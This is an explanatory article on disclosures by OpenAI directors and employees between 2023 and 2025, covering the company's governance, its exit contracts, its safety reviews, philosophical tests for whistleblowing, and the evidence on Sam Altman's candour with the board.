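# Disclosures by AI lab insiders from 2023 to 2025 and their consequences

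## What was disclosed, and how was OpenAI run at the time?

Between November 2023 and July 2024, directors and employees of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made claims about it that its management had not made public. The board announced that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had not been candid with it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, said that a security memo he had sent to directors was one reason the company fired him. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, left without signing a contract that would have barred him from criticising OpenAI, and expected to lose his equity as a result. Unnamed staff told the *Washington Post* that the company had rushed safety tests of a new model, GPT-4o. An open letter, complaints to regulators, testimony in Congress and new laws followed.

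"Insider disclosure" here means a director, employee or former employee passing on information about a company that its management has not released, whether to the board, a regulator, outside researchers, the press or the public. This is broader than whistleblowing in the usual legal sense, which generally involves reporting lawbreaking. Much of what OpenAI's insiders complained about was probably legal.

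| Date | Who disclosed | To whom | Subject | Evidence at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 November 2023 | Four of OpenAI's six directors | The public | Altman's candour with the board | A board statement without examples |
| April 2024 (dismissal), June 2024 (public account) | Aschenbrenner | Directors first, later a podcast audience | Weak security | One person's account |
| April to May 2024 | Kokotajlo | Readers of an online forum, then the news site Vox | Exit contracts that forbade criticism | Kokotajlo's account, then company documents |
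| 12 July 2024 | Unnamed staff | The *Washington Post* | Hurried testing of GPT-4o | Anonymous sources |

These disclosures were different kinds of act. The directors made a decision within their authority and gave a reason for it. Aschenbrenner raised an alarm inside the company, and the public heard of it only after he was dismissed. Kokotajlo revealed rather little at first, and his case is mainly about his refusal to sign. Only the GPT-4o story was an ordinary leak to a newspaper. A rule that suits one of these cases, such as going to the board first, may make no sense for another.

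The evidence was also uneven. Outsiders could check the claim against documents within weeks only in the dispute over exit contracts. Gizmodo reported in May 2024 that Vox had obtained hundreds of leaked documents, some of them signed by senior executives. The public had to take someone's word for the other claims. Much of the later evidence comes from a lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, an early funder who now owns a rival company. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had dismissed Altman, were among the witnesses when the case reached a jury in 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

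Some observers found the disclosures thin. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, a newsletter article of June 2024, counted one specific complaint from Kokotajlo in the press coverage of the open letter, and noted the signers' explanation that their contracts forbade them to say more. That explanation is plausible but calls for caution, because outsiders cannot tell a well-founded complaint from an empty one if the signers are barred from giving details.

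All four cases come from OpenAI, as do most of the other well-known ones. Of the 13 people who signed the open letter in June 2024, 11 were current or former OpenAI employees, according to CNBC (2024). OpenAI may have behaved worse than its rivals, and the documents about its exit contracts are evidence of bad conduct. But its staff also seem to have been unusually willing to argue openly. In June 2024 a departing employee told Altman in a companywide chat channel that they no longer trusted the company's leadership, according to messages seen by reporters for CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024). A company whose staff argue openly will produce more disclosures than one whose staff keep quiet, even if the two behave equally well.

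Press coverage also leads to more coverage. In June 2025 two watchdog groups published "The OpenAI Files", a long compilation of concerns about the company. *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025) noted that news outlets had already reported much of it. Coverage continued in 2026 with Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, which describes emails in which staff worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. Nobody knows what a comparable trial would reveal at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so the number of cases is a poor guide to which company behaved worst.

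### A charity in control of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity. Its stated mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. By 2019 its leaders had decided that they needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff, but a charity has no shares to sell. OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP, in which investors and employees could hold a stake. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. Anything above the cap belonged to the charity, whose board controlled the company. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the mission came before their own returns.

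In an ordinary corporation, the shareholders elect the directors, who owe them duties of care and loyalty. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains that a charity has no shareholders, so its directors owe those duties to its purposes, and usually only a fellow director or the state attorney general can sue to enforce them. OpenAI's charity extended its duties to the company it controlled. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the company's later restructuring, wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the company had changed its own duties by contract to match the charity's, and that the charity's full management control gave the board the power to act on them.

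The company described itself the same way. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) said that the charity's principal beneficiary was humanity, not OpenAI's investors, that independent directors held no equity, and that Microsoft had no seat on the board. Microsoft was by then the largest outside backer. It had invested $13 billion by November 2023, according to Fortune (2023), and its chief executive learned of Altman's dismissal about a minute before the public did.

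Six people sat on the board that month. Three were executives: Altman, president Greg Brockman, who also chaired the board, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Altman had told the Senate in June that most directors were independent, but by November only half were. *Non-profit motives*, an article from November 2023, notes that a majority of directors could add or remove a member. The outsiders therefore needed a fourth vote to remove Altman, and Sutskever joined them.

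The design therefore depended on a few people. Aprill and Chan Loui, scholars of nonprofit law writing with Jill Horwitz, concluded that protecting the charitable purpose would depend on how the directors exercised their duties. Half of those directors had jobs elsewhere, and they must have learned most of what they knew about products and safety reviews from the executives they were supervising, so they needed those executives to be candid. In the statement that OpenAI (2023) published on 17 November, the directors said Altman's lack of candour had hindered the board's ability "to exercise its responsibilities". Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, reported that David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance whom Musk's lawyer questioned at the 2026 trial, testified that a charity's board may properly discharge a chief executive who is not advancing the mission.

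OpenAI restructured in October 2025 and removed the profit caps, as *Our structure* on its website describes. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business and appoints its directors, but it now holds ordinary shares. When the deal closed, it held 26% of the total and Microsoft held roughly 27%. Of the six directors in 2023, only Altman and D'Angelo now sit on the foundation's board.

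### Equity that staff could sell only with the company's help

OpenAI paid its employees partly in units that entitled them to a share of future profits. Employees earned the units over time, and those already earned were called "vested". Because the company was private, employees could not sell their units on a stock exchange and had to wait for a tender offer, an organised sale in which investors buy units from staff at a set price.

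OpenAI had held three such rounds by June 2024, according to CNBC: in mid-2021, between April and June 2023, and between November 2023 and March 2024. The third valued the company at $86 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024), about three times the $29 billion of the year before.

OpenAI decided who could take part in its tender offers and on what terms. In at least two rounds, current employees could sell up to $10 million of equity and former employees up to $2 million, and former employees typically sold months later. Those who had gone to competitors could not join the tender and had to arrange direct sales to OpenAI or to investors it had approved. OpenAI said that everyone selling in the same tender must by law receive certain information, and that it did not want rivals to see, for instance, the terms of an unannounced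 deal with Microsoft. It said it dealt with current staff first to avoid delaying their sale. This explains why former employees had to wait, but does much less to explain why their limit was five times lower.

Former staff worried more about another clause, in a company document, that allowed OpenAI to buy back a former employee's interest at any time for its "fair market value". The tax forms that staff filed when they received units had put that value at $0. OpenAI said that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity or forced a sale at zero, and that it had offered all eligible current and former staff the same price. Doug Brayley, a partner at the law firm Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that private companies generally keep a lot of discretion over buybacks. In June 2024 OpenAI told staff that current and former employees would take part equally in future rounds, a change that Fortune (2024)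 attributed to criticism of the earlier ones.

So the company had a good deal of power over anyone thinking of speaking out, including people who had already left. The same equity also gave employees collective power over the board. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls employees and Microsoft "superstakeholders" because they shared shareholders' interest in profit but, unlike shareholders, could cripple the company by leaving. OpenAI's founders had protected the board from investors but not from the people it could not do without. The chapter describes its view of how much this decided the events of November 2023 as speculative. The incentive itself is clear enough, since a lucrative share sale was pending when the board acted.

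### Secrecy and silence

Nondisclosure and nondisparagement agreements come up repeatedly in these cases, and people often confuse them. A nondisclosure agreement forbids someone to reveal a company's confidential information, while a nondisparagement agreement forbids them to criticise the company, even using facts that are already public.

Suppose a former employee thinks a company tests its models too little. A nondisclosure agreement bars her from publishing the internal test schedule, but she may still call the company reckless based on public information. A nondisparagement agreement bars that criticism too. Nondisclosure agreements are routine in technology firms and protect things that safety advocates also want kept secret, such as the files that make up a trained model. A ban on criticism is much harder to justify on safety grounds.

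Kelsey Piper, the Vox reporter who obtained OpenAI's exit agreement, wrote in May 2024 that it barred former staff from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and that even admitting the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who declined to sign could lose all their vested equity.

New employees signed papers promising to sign a "general release" within sixty days of leaving. That phrase normally means a waiver of legal claims, and few people gave it much thought. They saw only when they left that the release also required confidentiality and barred criticism of the company. The exit papers seen by CNBC added that a leaver who did not sign would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events", so even those who kept their units might be unable to sell them. While these terms held, outsiders could not tell whether a former employee who did not criticize OpenAI was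 content or bound by the agreement.

### Who checked the models

OpenAI formed its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike led it, and Aschenbrenner worked on it. The team did research, and others made decisions about releases. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years. Leike resigned in May 2024, complaining that the team had at times struggled to get enough of it, and OpenAI dissolved the team the same month.

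OpenAI and Microsoft jointly ran the Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed certain models before release. Its importance became clear mainly through the 2026 trial. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified that Microsoft had put a version of GPT-4 into use in India before the board had evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. Campbell did not think the model posed a huge risk, but she was concerned about the precedent. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, also testified about a model said to have clearance to skip an internal safety review, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*.

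In December 2023, OpenAI adopted the Preparedness Framework, a published procedure that required staff to test new models for catastrophic risks and score the results. Under its main rule, the company would not release a model that scored above "Medium" until safeguards had brought the score back down (OpenAI, 2024). A Safety Advisory Group drawn from several departments reviewed the results and advised the company's leaders, who made the final decision under the board's oversight.

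The group could advise against a release but could not prevent one. If an employee thought management had overruled good advice, or had never waited for it, the only authority left to turn to inside OpenAI was the board. After November 2023, most of the directors who had tried to use the board's powers against Altman were no longer on it.

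## How can anyone judge whether a disclosure was justified?

A disclosure was "justified when made" if it was reasonable given what the person knew, the other routes open to them and the likely harms. It was "borne out" if later evidence has shown that its main claims were true. People often use "justified" for both, but a disclosure can be one without the other.

Suppose an engineer at a chemical plant reads test logs in which a safety valve fails one time in twenty. She tells her manager and then the plant's directors, but nobody acts, so she takes the logs to the regulator. Inspectors find that the valve works and the sensor was faulty. Her disclosure was justified when she made it, even though her concern turned out to be mistaken. At another plant, a technician overhears a rumour about bad valves and passes it to a newspaper that evening, along with the site's security plans. The valves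 do turn out to be bad, but he was still reckless, since he would have done the same with a false rumour.

A disclosure usually contains more than one claim, so anyone who asks whether it was borne out has to say which claim they mean. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could start a chain reaction and cause an enormous explosion. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, recount that Rotblat at first resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out he confided in colleagues because he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, and so set off Britain's own bomb project. He was right about the physics, but he later decided that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project.

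### De George's conditions

Most philosophers who write about whistleblowing assume that it needs a justification. The usual reason, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics*, is that employees owe their firm some loyalty. Others reply that a job is only an exchange of labour for money, which creates no such duty. OpenAI's staff had agreed to put the charity's mission first, so an insider could argue that loyalty to OpenAI meant opposing its managers. That argument is strong for the directors, whose legal duty was to the charity's purposes, but weaker for an employee who had also promised to keep the company's secrets.

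The philosopher Richard De George proposed the best-known conditions. He was writing about engineers and other workers in large corporations who want to go public about an unsafe product. Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, reproduces the passage. On De George's view, going public is morally permissible if:

1. the product will do serious and considerable harm;
2. the employees have told their superiors; and
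3. having got no satisfaction there, they have exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board of directors.

It becomes obligatory if two more conditions hold:

4. the employee has documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that the company is wrong; and
5. there is strong evidence that publicity will in fact prevent the harm.

Another version of the fifth condition requires only a reasonable chance of success. The strict wording would oblige almost nobody to disclose, because hardly anyone has strong evidence in advance that a newspaper story will work.

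The reasoning behind the list is that preventing a grave harm can outweigh loyalty, but that nobody has to make a huge sacrifice for a small chance of doing good. The sacrifice can be real. Tyler Shultz reported the blood-testing company Theranos to a state regulator in 2015, and its lawyers pursued him and his family at a cost to them of hundreds of thousands of dollars. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, examined 30 well-known whistleblowers from 1978 to 2020, across 15 industries. Between 57% and 67% of them suffered retaliation, and between 43% and 57% suffered damage to their careers. (The figures are ranges because the record is unclear in some cases.)

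De George's first condition concerns the harm that the product will do, rather than the harm that an employee has good reason to expect. Taken literally, it implies that the engineer with the faulty sensor did something impermissible, because her valve was never going to hurt anyone. That reading removes the distinction between a disclosure that was "justified when made" and one that was "borne out". A more sensible reading considers the harm that a reasonable person with her evidence would expect. But then the quality of her evidence affects whether she may speak at all, whereas in De George's list it affects only whether she must.

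The conditions are also easier to apply to a defective product than to an AI company. OpenAI's insiders mostly complained about security, testing and honesty. When they feared a disaster, its probability was unknown. The third condition is also hard to apply to a director. An employee can take a complaint to the board, as Aschenbrenner did, but a director has nowhere higher to go inside the company.

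In Beri and Baker's sample, half of the whistleblowers made their first report internally, while at least 83% made their last one to an outsider. These figures probably understate how often internal channels work, because Beri and Baker drew their cases from lists of famous whistleblowers, and an employee whose manager listens and fixes the problem seldom becomes famous.

### Davis's objection

Michael Davis, another philosopher, thought that accounts like De George's failed to describe most actual whistleblowers. He called the mismatches paradoxes, and Kline (2006), in *On complicity theory*, lists them as burden, missing harm and failure. Whistleblowers usually suffer greatly, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to help others when doing so takes only a modest sacrifice. Some reveal wrongs that do no serious harm in the ordinary sense. Many prevent nothing, because nobody listens or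 the harm has already happened.

Davis tested this on the case of Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who testified to the presidential commission on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. His testimony came too late to save the crew but could still keep a false account out of the official record. Davis argued, however, that calling a false record a "harm" stretches the word to mean little more than "moral wrong".

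Davis instead derives the duty to speak "from complicity in wrongdoing rather than from the ability to prevent harm", as quoted in *Whistleblowing*, a teaching page from Oxford University Press. On this view, an employee must speak publicly if she believes that her firm is doing something seriously wrong and that her work will contribute to it unless she reveals what she knows. A researcher who helps train a model and thinks the company is deceiving the public about its safety would therefore have a duty to say so, even if the company was certain to release the model anyway.

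This explains rather well why people resign and speak when they expect to lose. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Davis's account covers only current insiders, and so leaves out Jeffrey Wigand, who exposed the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, and Edward Snowden. It would also leave out Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo, who both went public after leaving OpenAI. One could extend the account to Kokotajlo by arguing that a former employee who keeps his equity in return for never criticising the company still helps it look better than it is, so refusing to sign such an agreement ends his complicity.

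Kline rejects the paradoxes, arguing that they rest on misreadings of the older theory and of cases such as Challenger and the Ford Pinto. Kline mainly objects that complicity cannot explain why governments and the public encourage and protect whistleblowers, even when the company stands to lose its reputation, jobs and shareholder value. This seems right, because legislators pass protection laws to hear about dangers in time, not to give engineers a clear conscience. Complicity may be the better guide for an insider deciding what to do, but outsiders judging a disclosure have more reason to care about harm.

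Another view is that speaking up is part of the job. Jing (2024), in *Speaking Truth to Power*, attributes this view to Ceva and Bocchiola, who see whistleblowing as a way for an organisation to correct itself. Jing objects that it works only in organisations that are already fairly transparent. The view fits the OpenAI directors better than anyone else in these cases, since supervising Altman was their job.

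### The unilateralist's curse

De George and Davis both consider a single employee with a secret. In practice many people know the same secret, and any of them can reveal it. Bostrom and colleagues argue that this alone makes disclosure too likely, even if everyone means well, a problem they call the unilateralist's curse.

The name "unilateralist's curse" comes from the "winner's curse" in auctions. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) explains that each bidder has only a partial idea of what an item is worth, and the bidder who overestimates it most wins and so may pay too much. Similarly, when several people could reveal a secret, the person with the most favorable view of disclosure decides for everyone.

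The model is short. Let V be the true value of a disclosure to the common good, so that V is negative if disclosure does more harm than good. Each of N insiders estimates V with an independent random error, and discloses if the estimate comes out above zero. Write F(x) for the probability that an error is smaller than x. One insider then stays silent with probability F(−V), and all N stay silent with probability F(−V) multiplied by itself N times. The probability that at least one of them discloses is therefore

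P = 1 − F(−V)^N

Suppose disclosure is actually worth −1, and insiders' errors in estimating its value follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. F(1) is about 0.84, so a single insider discloses by mistake with probability 16%. The probability that at least one discloses is 58% with five insiders and 82% with ten. Nobody in this example is selfish or careless, but one insider who overestimates the value enough can disclose even if the group's average estimate is accurate.

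Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the effect. They could pool what they know, although telling colleagues a secret may itself be the disclosure in dispute. They could also defer to a vote or an existing institution. The removal of Altman had a similar check because it required four of the six directors, whereas any single employee could telephone a reporter.

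Insiders who cannot consult each other can still set a higher threshold for disclosing. If the true values of possible disclosures vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of four insiders should disclose only when their own estimate exceeds 1. By the formula above, this cuts the chance that someone makes a disclosure worth −1 from 50% to about 9%. The chance for a disclosure worth +1 falls only from almost 100% to 94%, because just one of the four needs an estimate above 1. So when several people are in a position to speak, each can be considerably more cautious with little risk of suppressing a valuable disclosure.

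The obvious counterexample is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American policy in Vietnam. Most of his colleagues with access presumably thought the papers should stay secret, so under the principle he should apparently have kept quiet. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history might not have gone better if everyone had followed the principle. They suggest that people may remember the unilateral acts that went well and forget the others, and that an imaginary vote on the leak could include outsiders, many of whom might have favoured it. They also accept that where other pressures already hold people back, the curse may bring the number of disclosures closer to the right level.

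The model may fit AI companies badly for that last reason, and also because insiders do not all know the same things. It assumes that their estimates are equally reliable, but a real discloser may have read test results or sat in meetings that most of her colleagues did not. Their silence is then poor evidence that she is wrong, and even poorer when a contract enforces it. Suppose that fear of losing their equity stops four out of five of the people who would otherwise have disclosed. Among ten insiders, the chance of a disclosure worth −1 then drops from 82% to 28%, even if none of them follows a principle of conformity. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, argues more generally that punishment, loyalty and the habit of conforming already discourage people from acting alone. A commenter there adds that most of those who could have leaked the Pentagon Papers had taken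 part in what the papers revealed, so they were hardly neutral judges of the common good.

Armstrong argues that the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and names future AI as all three. It matters less when society catches individual mistakes later, as it often does. A researcher can safely be too hopeful about a new malaria drug, for example, because years of trials will follow. For disclosures, much depends on what the insider reveals. Journalists, courts and the company itself can challenge a mistaken claim about a chief executive's honesty, but nobody can take back a published security weakness or a training method that a rival has copied. The curse is therefore a good reason for caution with technical secrets, but a much weaker reason to stay silent about how managers behave.

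### Five tests for each case

The same five questions apply to each of the OpenAI disclosures:

1. Was it true?
2. Did the person try other routes?
3. Did they reveal no more than they needed to?
4. What changed as a result?
5. What harm followed?

Whether a disclosure was justified depends on the evidence the person had at the time, the harm they could foresee, what other ways they had to raise the concern, and whether they disclosed only what was needed. Whether the claims later proved true is a separate question. The actual results, good and bad, show whether the disclosure was worth having, but they should not change anyone's view of whether the person acted reasonably.

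The truth of some claims is much easier to check than that of others. Reading a contract can settle whether it forbids criticism, but "not candid" and "rushed" are judgements, and people who agree on every date and email can still disagree about them. It helps to separate the facts an insider alleged from the words they chose to describe them. A successful warning can also look false afterwards. If a company prevents a disaster by quietly fixing the weakness an employee complained of, the employee can seem to have exaggerated.

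Whether a disclosure was justified depends partly on whether the insider had other routes. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022) distinguishes reports inside an organisation, reports to the proper authorities and reports to the public through the media, and says public reports raise the most ethical questions. But another route counts only if it existed and had some chance of working. A regulator, for instance, can do little about conduct that is worrying but lawful.

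**Restraint.** Delmas (2015) argues in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing* that leaking classified state information can be justified when it is "suitably constrained" and exposes something the public ought to know and debate. A similar standard is reasonable for companies, although it is harder to meet on some subjects. Someone can prove that an exit contract bans criticism just by showing the contract, but proving that a laboratory's security is weak may require describing the weakness, which would help thieves.

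**Effects.** This is the hardest of the five questions to answer, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the disclosure. Timing alone is weak evidence that a disclosure caused a change. OpenAI changed its share-sale rules in June 2024 after weeks of bad publicity, for example, but several people were criticising the company at once, reporters were asking about the sales directly, and OpenAI might eventually have changed the rules anyway. The evidence is stronger if the decision-makers said at the time, preferably in private documents, that the disclosure was their reason. It also helps to know whether the change was already under way, and whether rival companies made the same change without a leak. Even good evidence usually shows only that a disclosure contributed to a change or brought it forward.

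**Harm.** Harms are similarly hard to attribute to a disclosure. A company that loses staff or a sale after a leak may have lost them for other reasons. A leak may also cause harm that outsiders are unlikely to hear about, for example if managers who fear another leak share less with their own safety researchers.

Well-known cases are a biased sample for judging any of these effects. Beri and Baker note this bias in their own data, which include only whistleblowers whose reports had some effect and omit failed reports and cases where everyone stayed silent. The disclosures at OpenAI are well known partly because something visible followed them. If an employee at another company warned the directors and they ignored the warning, or fixed the problem the same week, the public would probably never find out.

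## Had Sam Altman been candid with OpenAI's board?

The evidence that has come out since suggests that Altman was not consistently candid with the board. Directors have said, some under oath, that they learned of important events from people other than Altman and that some of what he told them was untrue. Altman denies trying to deceive them, and no court has decided who is right. Some of the accusations are much better supported than others.

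The directors gave no examples when they dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. Two days later they wrote, in similarly general terms, that his "lack of transparency" had undermined their ability to supervise the company (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*). Toner gave her first long public account on a podcast in May 2024. She said Altman had for years made the board's job difficult by withholding information, misrepresenting events at the company and "in some cases outright lying" (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She said the directors took so long to act because he always had an innocuous-sounding explanation.

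Other details came from insiders who spoke to Keach Hagey, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an excerpt from Hagey's book. Witnesses gave further details in *Musk v. Altman*, which went to trial in spring 2026.

A chief executive can fail to be candid without lying, for example by never mentioning a product launch to the directors, who cannot supervise something they do not know about. A false statement is more serious than an omission but harder to prove, because someone has to show both what he said and what was true.

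| Accusation against Altman | Main accusers | Type | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launched ChatGPT without telling the board | Toner, McCauley, former director Shivon Zilis | Omission | Established |
| Did not tell the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund | Directors, in Hagey's account | Omission | Ownership established, omission supported |
| Did not tell the board that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India before a safety review | Directors, in Hagey's account | Omission | Test established, omission supported |
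| Said that three GPT-4 features had safety approval when one did | Toner, in Hagey's account | False statement | Supported, but thinly |
| Misreported McCauley's view of Toner to another director | McCauley, Toner | False statement | Supported |
| Told Murati that lawyers had exempted a model from safety review | Murati | False statement to an executive | Supported |
| Intended to deceive the directors | Toner, McCauley | Motive | Disputed |

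"Established" here means people in a position to know have given matching accounts and Altman's side has not seriously contested the facts. "Supported" means the evidence favours the accusation but comes from few people or is not backed by a public document. "Disputed" means some evidence favours the accusation and some counts against it.

### What the directors did not know

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," Toner said on the podcast. McCauley testified in 2026 that Altman had not told the board about the decision to launch it, TechCrunch reported. Zilis, also a former director, told the court that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

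Zilis is a weak witness on her own. She works for Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company, and is the mother of four of his children. According to California Insider (2026), OpenAI's lawyers went through her messages to point out contradictions and presented her as an ally who acted for Musk inside the company. But McCauley and Toner make the same accusation, so it does not depend on her.

"The board" in these accounts must mean the outside directors, because Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were also directors and presumably knew that OpenAI was about to release ChatGPT. Altman may have seen it as a minor release that did not need the board's attention, which would make the omission careless rather than deceitful. Still, directors responsible for keeping a charity's AI work safe could reasonably expect to hear about a new public product before Twitter users did. OpenAI did not respond when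 Fortune asked about Toner's account.

According to Hagey's account, directors were surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which held $175 million and carried the company's name. His ownership meant that OpenAI's investors would see none of the fund's profits. Altman replied that he did not benefit from the fund. That may well be true, but the directors' complaint was that they had not known he owned it. A board needs a list of its chief executive's interests so that it can decide for itself which ones matter.

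McCauley testified that directors had worried more generally about undisclosed conflicts of interest. Musk's lawyers asked at the trial about OpenAI's dealings with companies in which Altman holds a stake. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) names the payments company Stripe, the chip startup Cerebras and the fusion company Helion. SiliconANGLE (2026) put Altman's share of Helion at about a third, worth roughly $1.6 billion. Directors would have reason to want full disclosure of holdings that large, but the holdings are not evidence that he hid the Startup Fund.

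Campbell's testimony, which TechCrunch reported, is good evidence that Microsoft put a version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine in India before the Deployment Safety Board had reviewed it. It is much weaker evidence about Altman's candour, because Campbell worked on one of OpenAI's safety teams and was never a director, and because Microsoft released the model. Showing that Altman lacked candour requires evidence that he knew about the test and kept quiet. Hagey's sources said that he failed to tell the board, but that doesn't establish when he found out.

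OpenAI's lawyers did little to weaken Campbell's testimony on this point. In cross-examination she accepted that building AGI probably required a lot of money and that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's company. Both concessions helped OpenAI against Musk, but neither concerned what happened in India.

### What Altman told them

According to Hagey, Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that the joint safety committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

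If this is right, it is probably the most damaging of the accusations directly concerning the board, because Altman would have given directors specific, false information about a safety check that they could not easily verify. It is also the accusation that documents could most easily settle, since the committee presumably recorded its approvals and the board presumably kept minutes. The public has only a summary of a reporter's account, which relied on insiders. Altman could have misunderstood which approvals had come through. Confusion over one feature would be easy to believe, but two out of three is a large error for a chief executive to make about something he knew to be controversial.

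The last dispute before the dismissal was about Toner's board seat. In October 2023 she and others published a paper that described Anthropic's approach to safety more favourably than OpenAI's. Toner said that Altman was furious and began lying to other directors to push her off the board. McCauley testified that Altman had lied to another director by saying that McCauley wanted Toner to go.

McCauley knows best what she thought, but she is a weaker witness to what Altman said, because he said it to somebody else. According to his own evidence, Sutskever found it "strange" that a director would publish such an article and thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate". He discussed that director's departure with Altman and supported it at least once. So Altman had not invented the idea that some directors wanted her out, and he may have convinced himself that McCauley agreed.

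Even so, a small board is quite easy to manipulate in this way. On a board of six, a director who wrongly believes that a colleague has made up her mind may give way, which makes the false report true. Toner said the directors were by then "already talking pretty seriously" about dismissing Altman, so the episode seems to have confirmed a suspicion they already had. It also gave Toner a personal stake in the outcome, which is a reason to give McCauley's account more weight than hers.

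### Sutskever's memo

In 2023 Sutskever sent the outside directors a 52-page memo about Altman. On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another.

Musk's lawyers questioned Sutskever about the memo in a sworn pretrial deposition on 1 October 2025. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, later posted online, records his account of how he came to write it. After he described his concerns to D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked if he had screenshots. Sutskever compiled the memo in response, and he believed the directors should dismiss Altman. He did not send it to the full board because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". He sent it using a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak. He also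 wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

Most of the screenshots, and possibly all of them, came from Murati. So did many of the allegations:

- Sutskever wrote that the startup incubator Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this, and she was passing on a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive. Sutskever did not ask Lightcap.
- He wrote that the payments company Stripe had in effect fired Brockman. This also came from Murati, and he did not ask Brockman.
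- He wrote that Altman had set Murati against Daniela Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. His source was Murati.
- He wrote that Altman had lied to Murati about a legal opinion on safety review. The opinion belonged to Jason Kwon, an OpenAI lawyer, and Sutskever did not ask Kwon.

When asked why he had not spoken to the people he named, he replied, "It didn't occur to me." He said he had fully believed what Murati told him. He suggested in the memo that the directors talk to several colleagues, but he did not know whether they had.

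Some of the memo was first-hand. Sutskever said that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, a senior researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run. He also blamed Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting the conditions set by Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic and had once wanted to lead all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. This sounds more like indecision than lying.

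The directors' agreement with one another is weaker evidence where they relied on the same source, and for the complaints about Altman's management, that source was very often Murati. The memo was largely about how Altman treated his executives, whereas the accusations about ChatGPT, the Startup Fund, the GPT-4 features, India and Toner's seat concerned the board's own dealings with him. The directors knew firsthand, for example, when they had first heard of ChatGPT. Toner testified that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had advanced ones that the board already had. The gaps in the memo therefore weaken the case that Altman was a bad manager more than the case that he was not candid with the board.

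Sutskever now thinks second-hand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation". When asked if he had since learned facts that changed his view, he said no. That answer carries some weight because a retraction might have helped OpenAI without hurting him. His stake in the company had grown since he left, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees.

There are also reasons to discount his evidence. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had been waiting until most directors were not "obviously friendly" with him. According to Republic World, he testified at the trial that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the board, but in the deposition he said he had not been planning a removal because it had not seemed feasible. On either account, he had a conclusion in mind before he assembled the document. His memory is also open to challenge. Toner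 disputes his account of a brief proposal to merge OpenAI with Anthropic that weekend, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board*.

### Murati under oath

Murati knew much of this first-hand, and in May 2026 the court in Oakland played a recording of her deposition. She testified that while OpenAI was preparing to release a new model, Altman told her that the legal department did not think the model needed to go to the Deployment Safety Board. When a lawyer asked if Altman had been telling the truth, she said "No", according to *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026).

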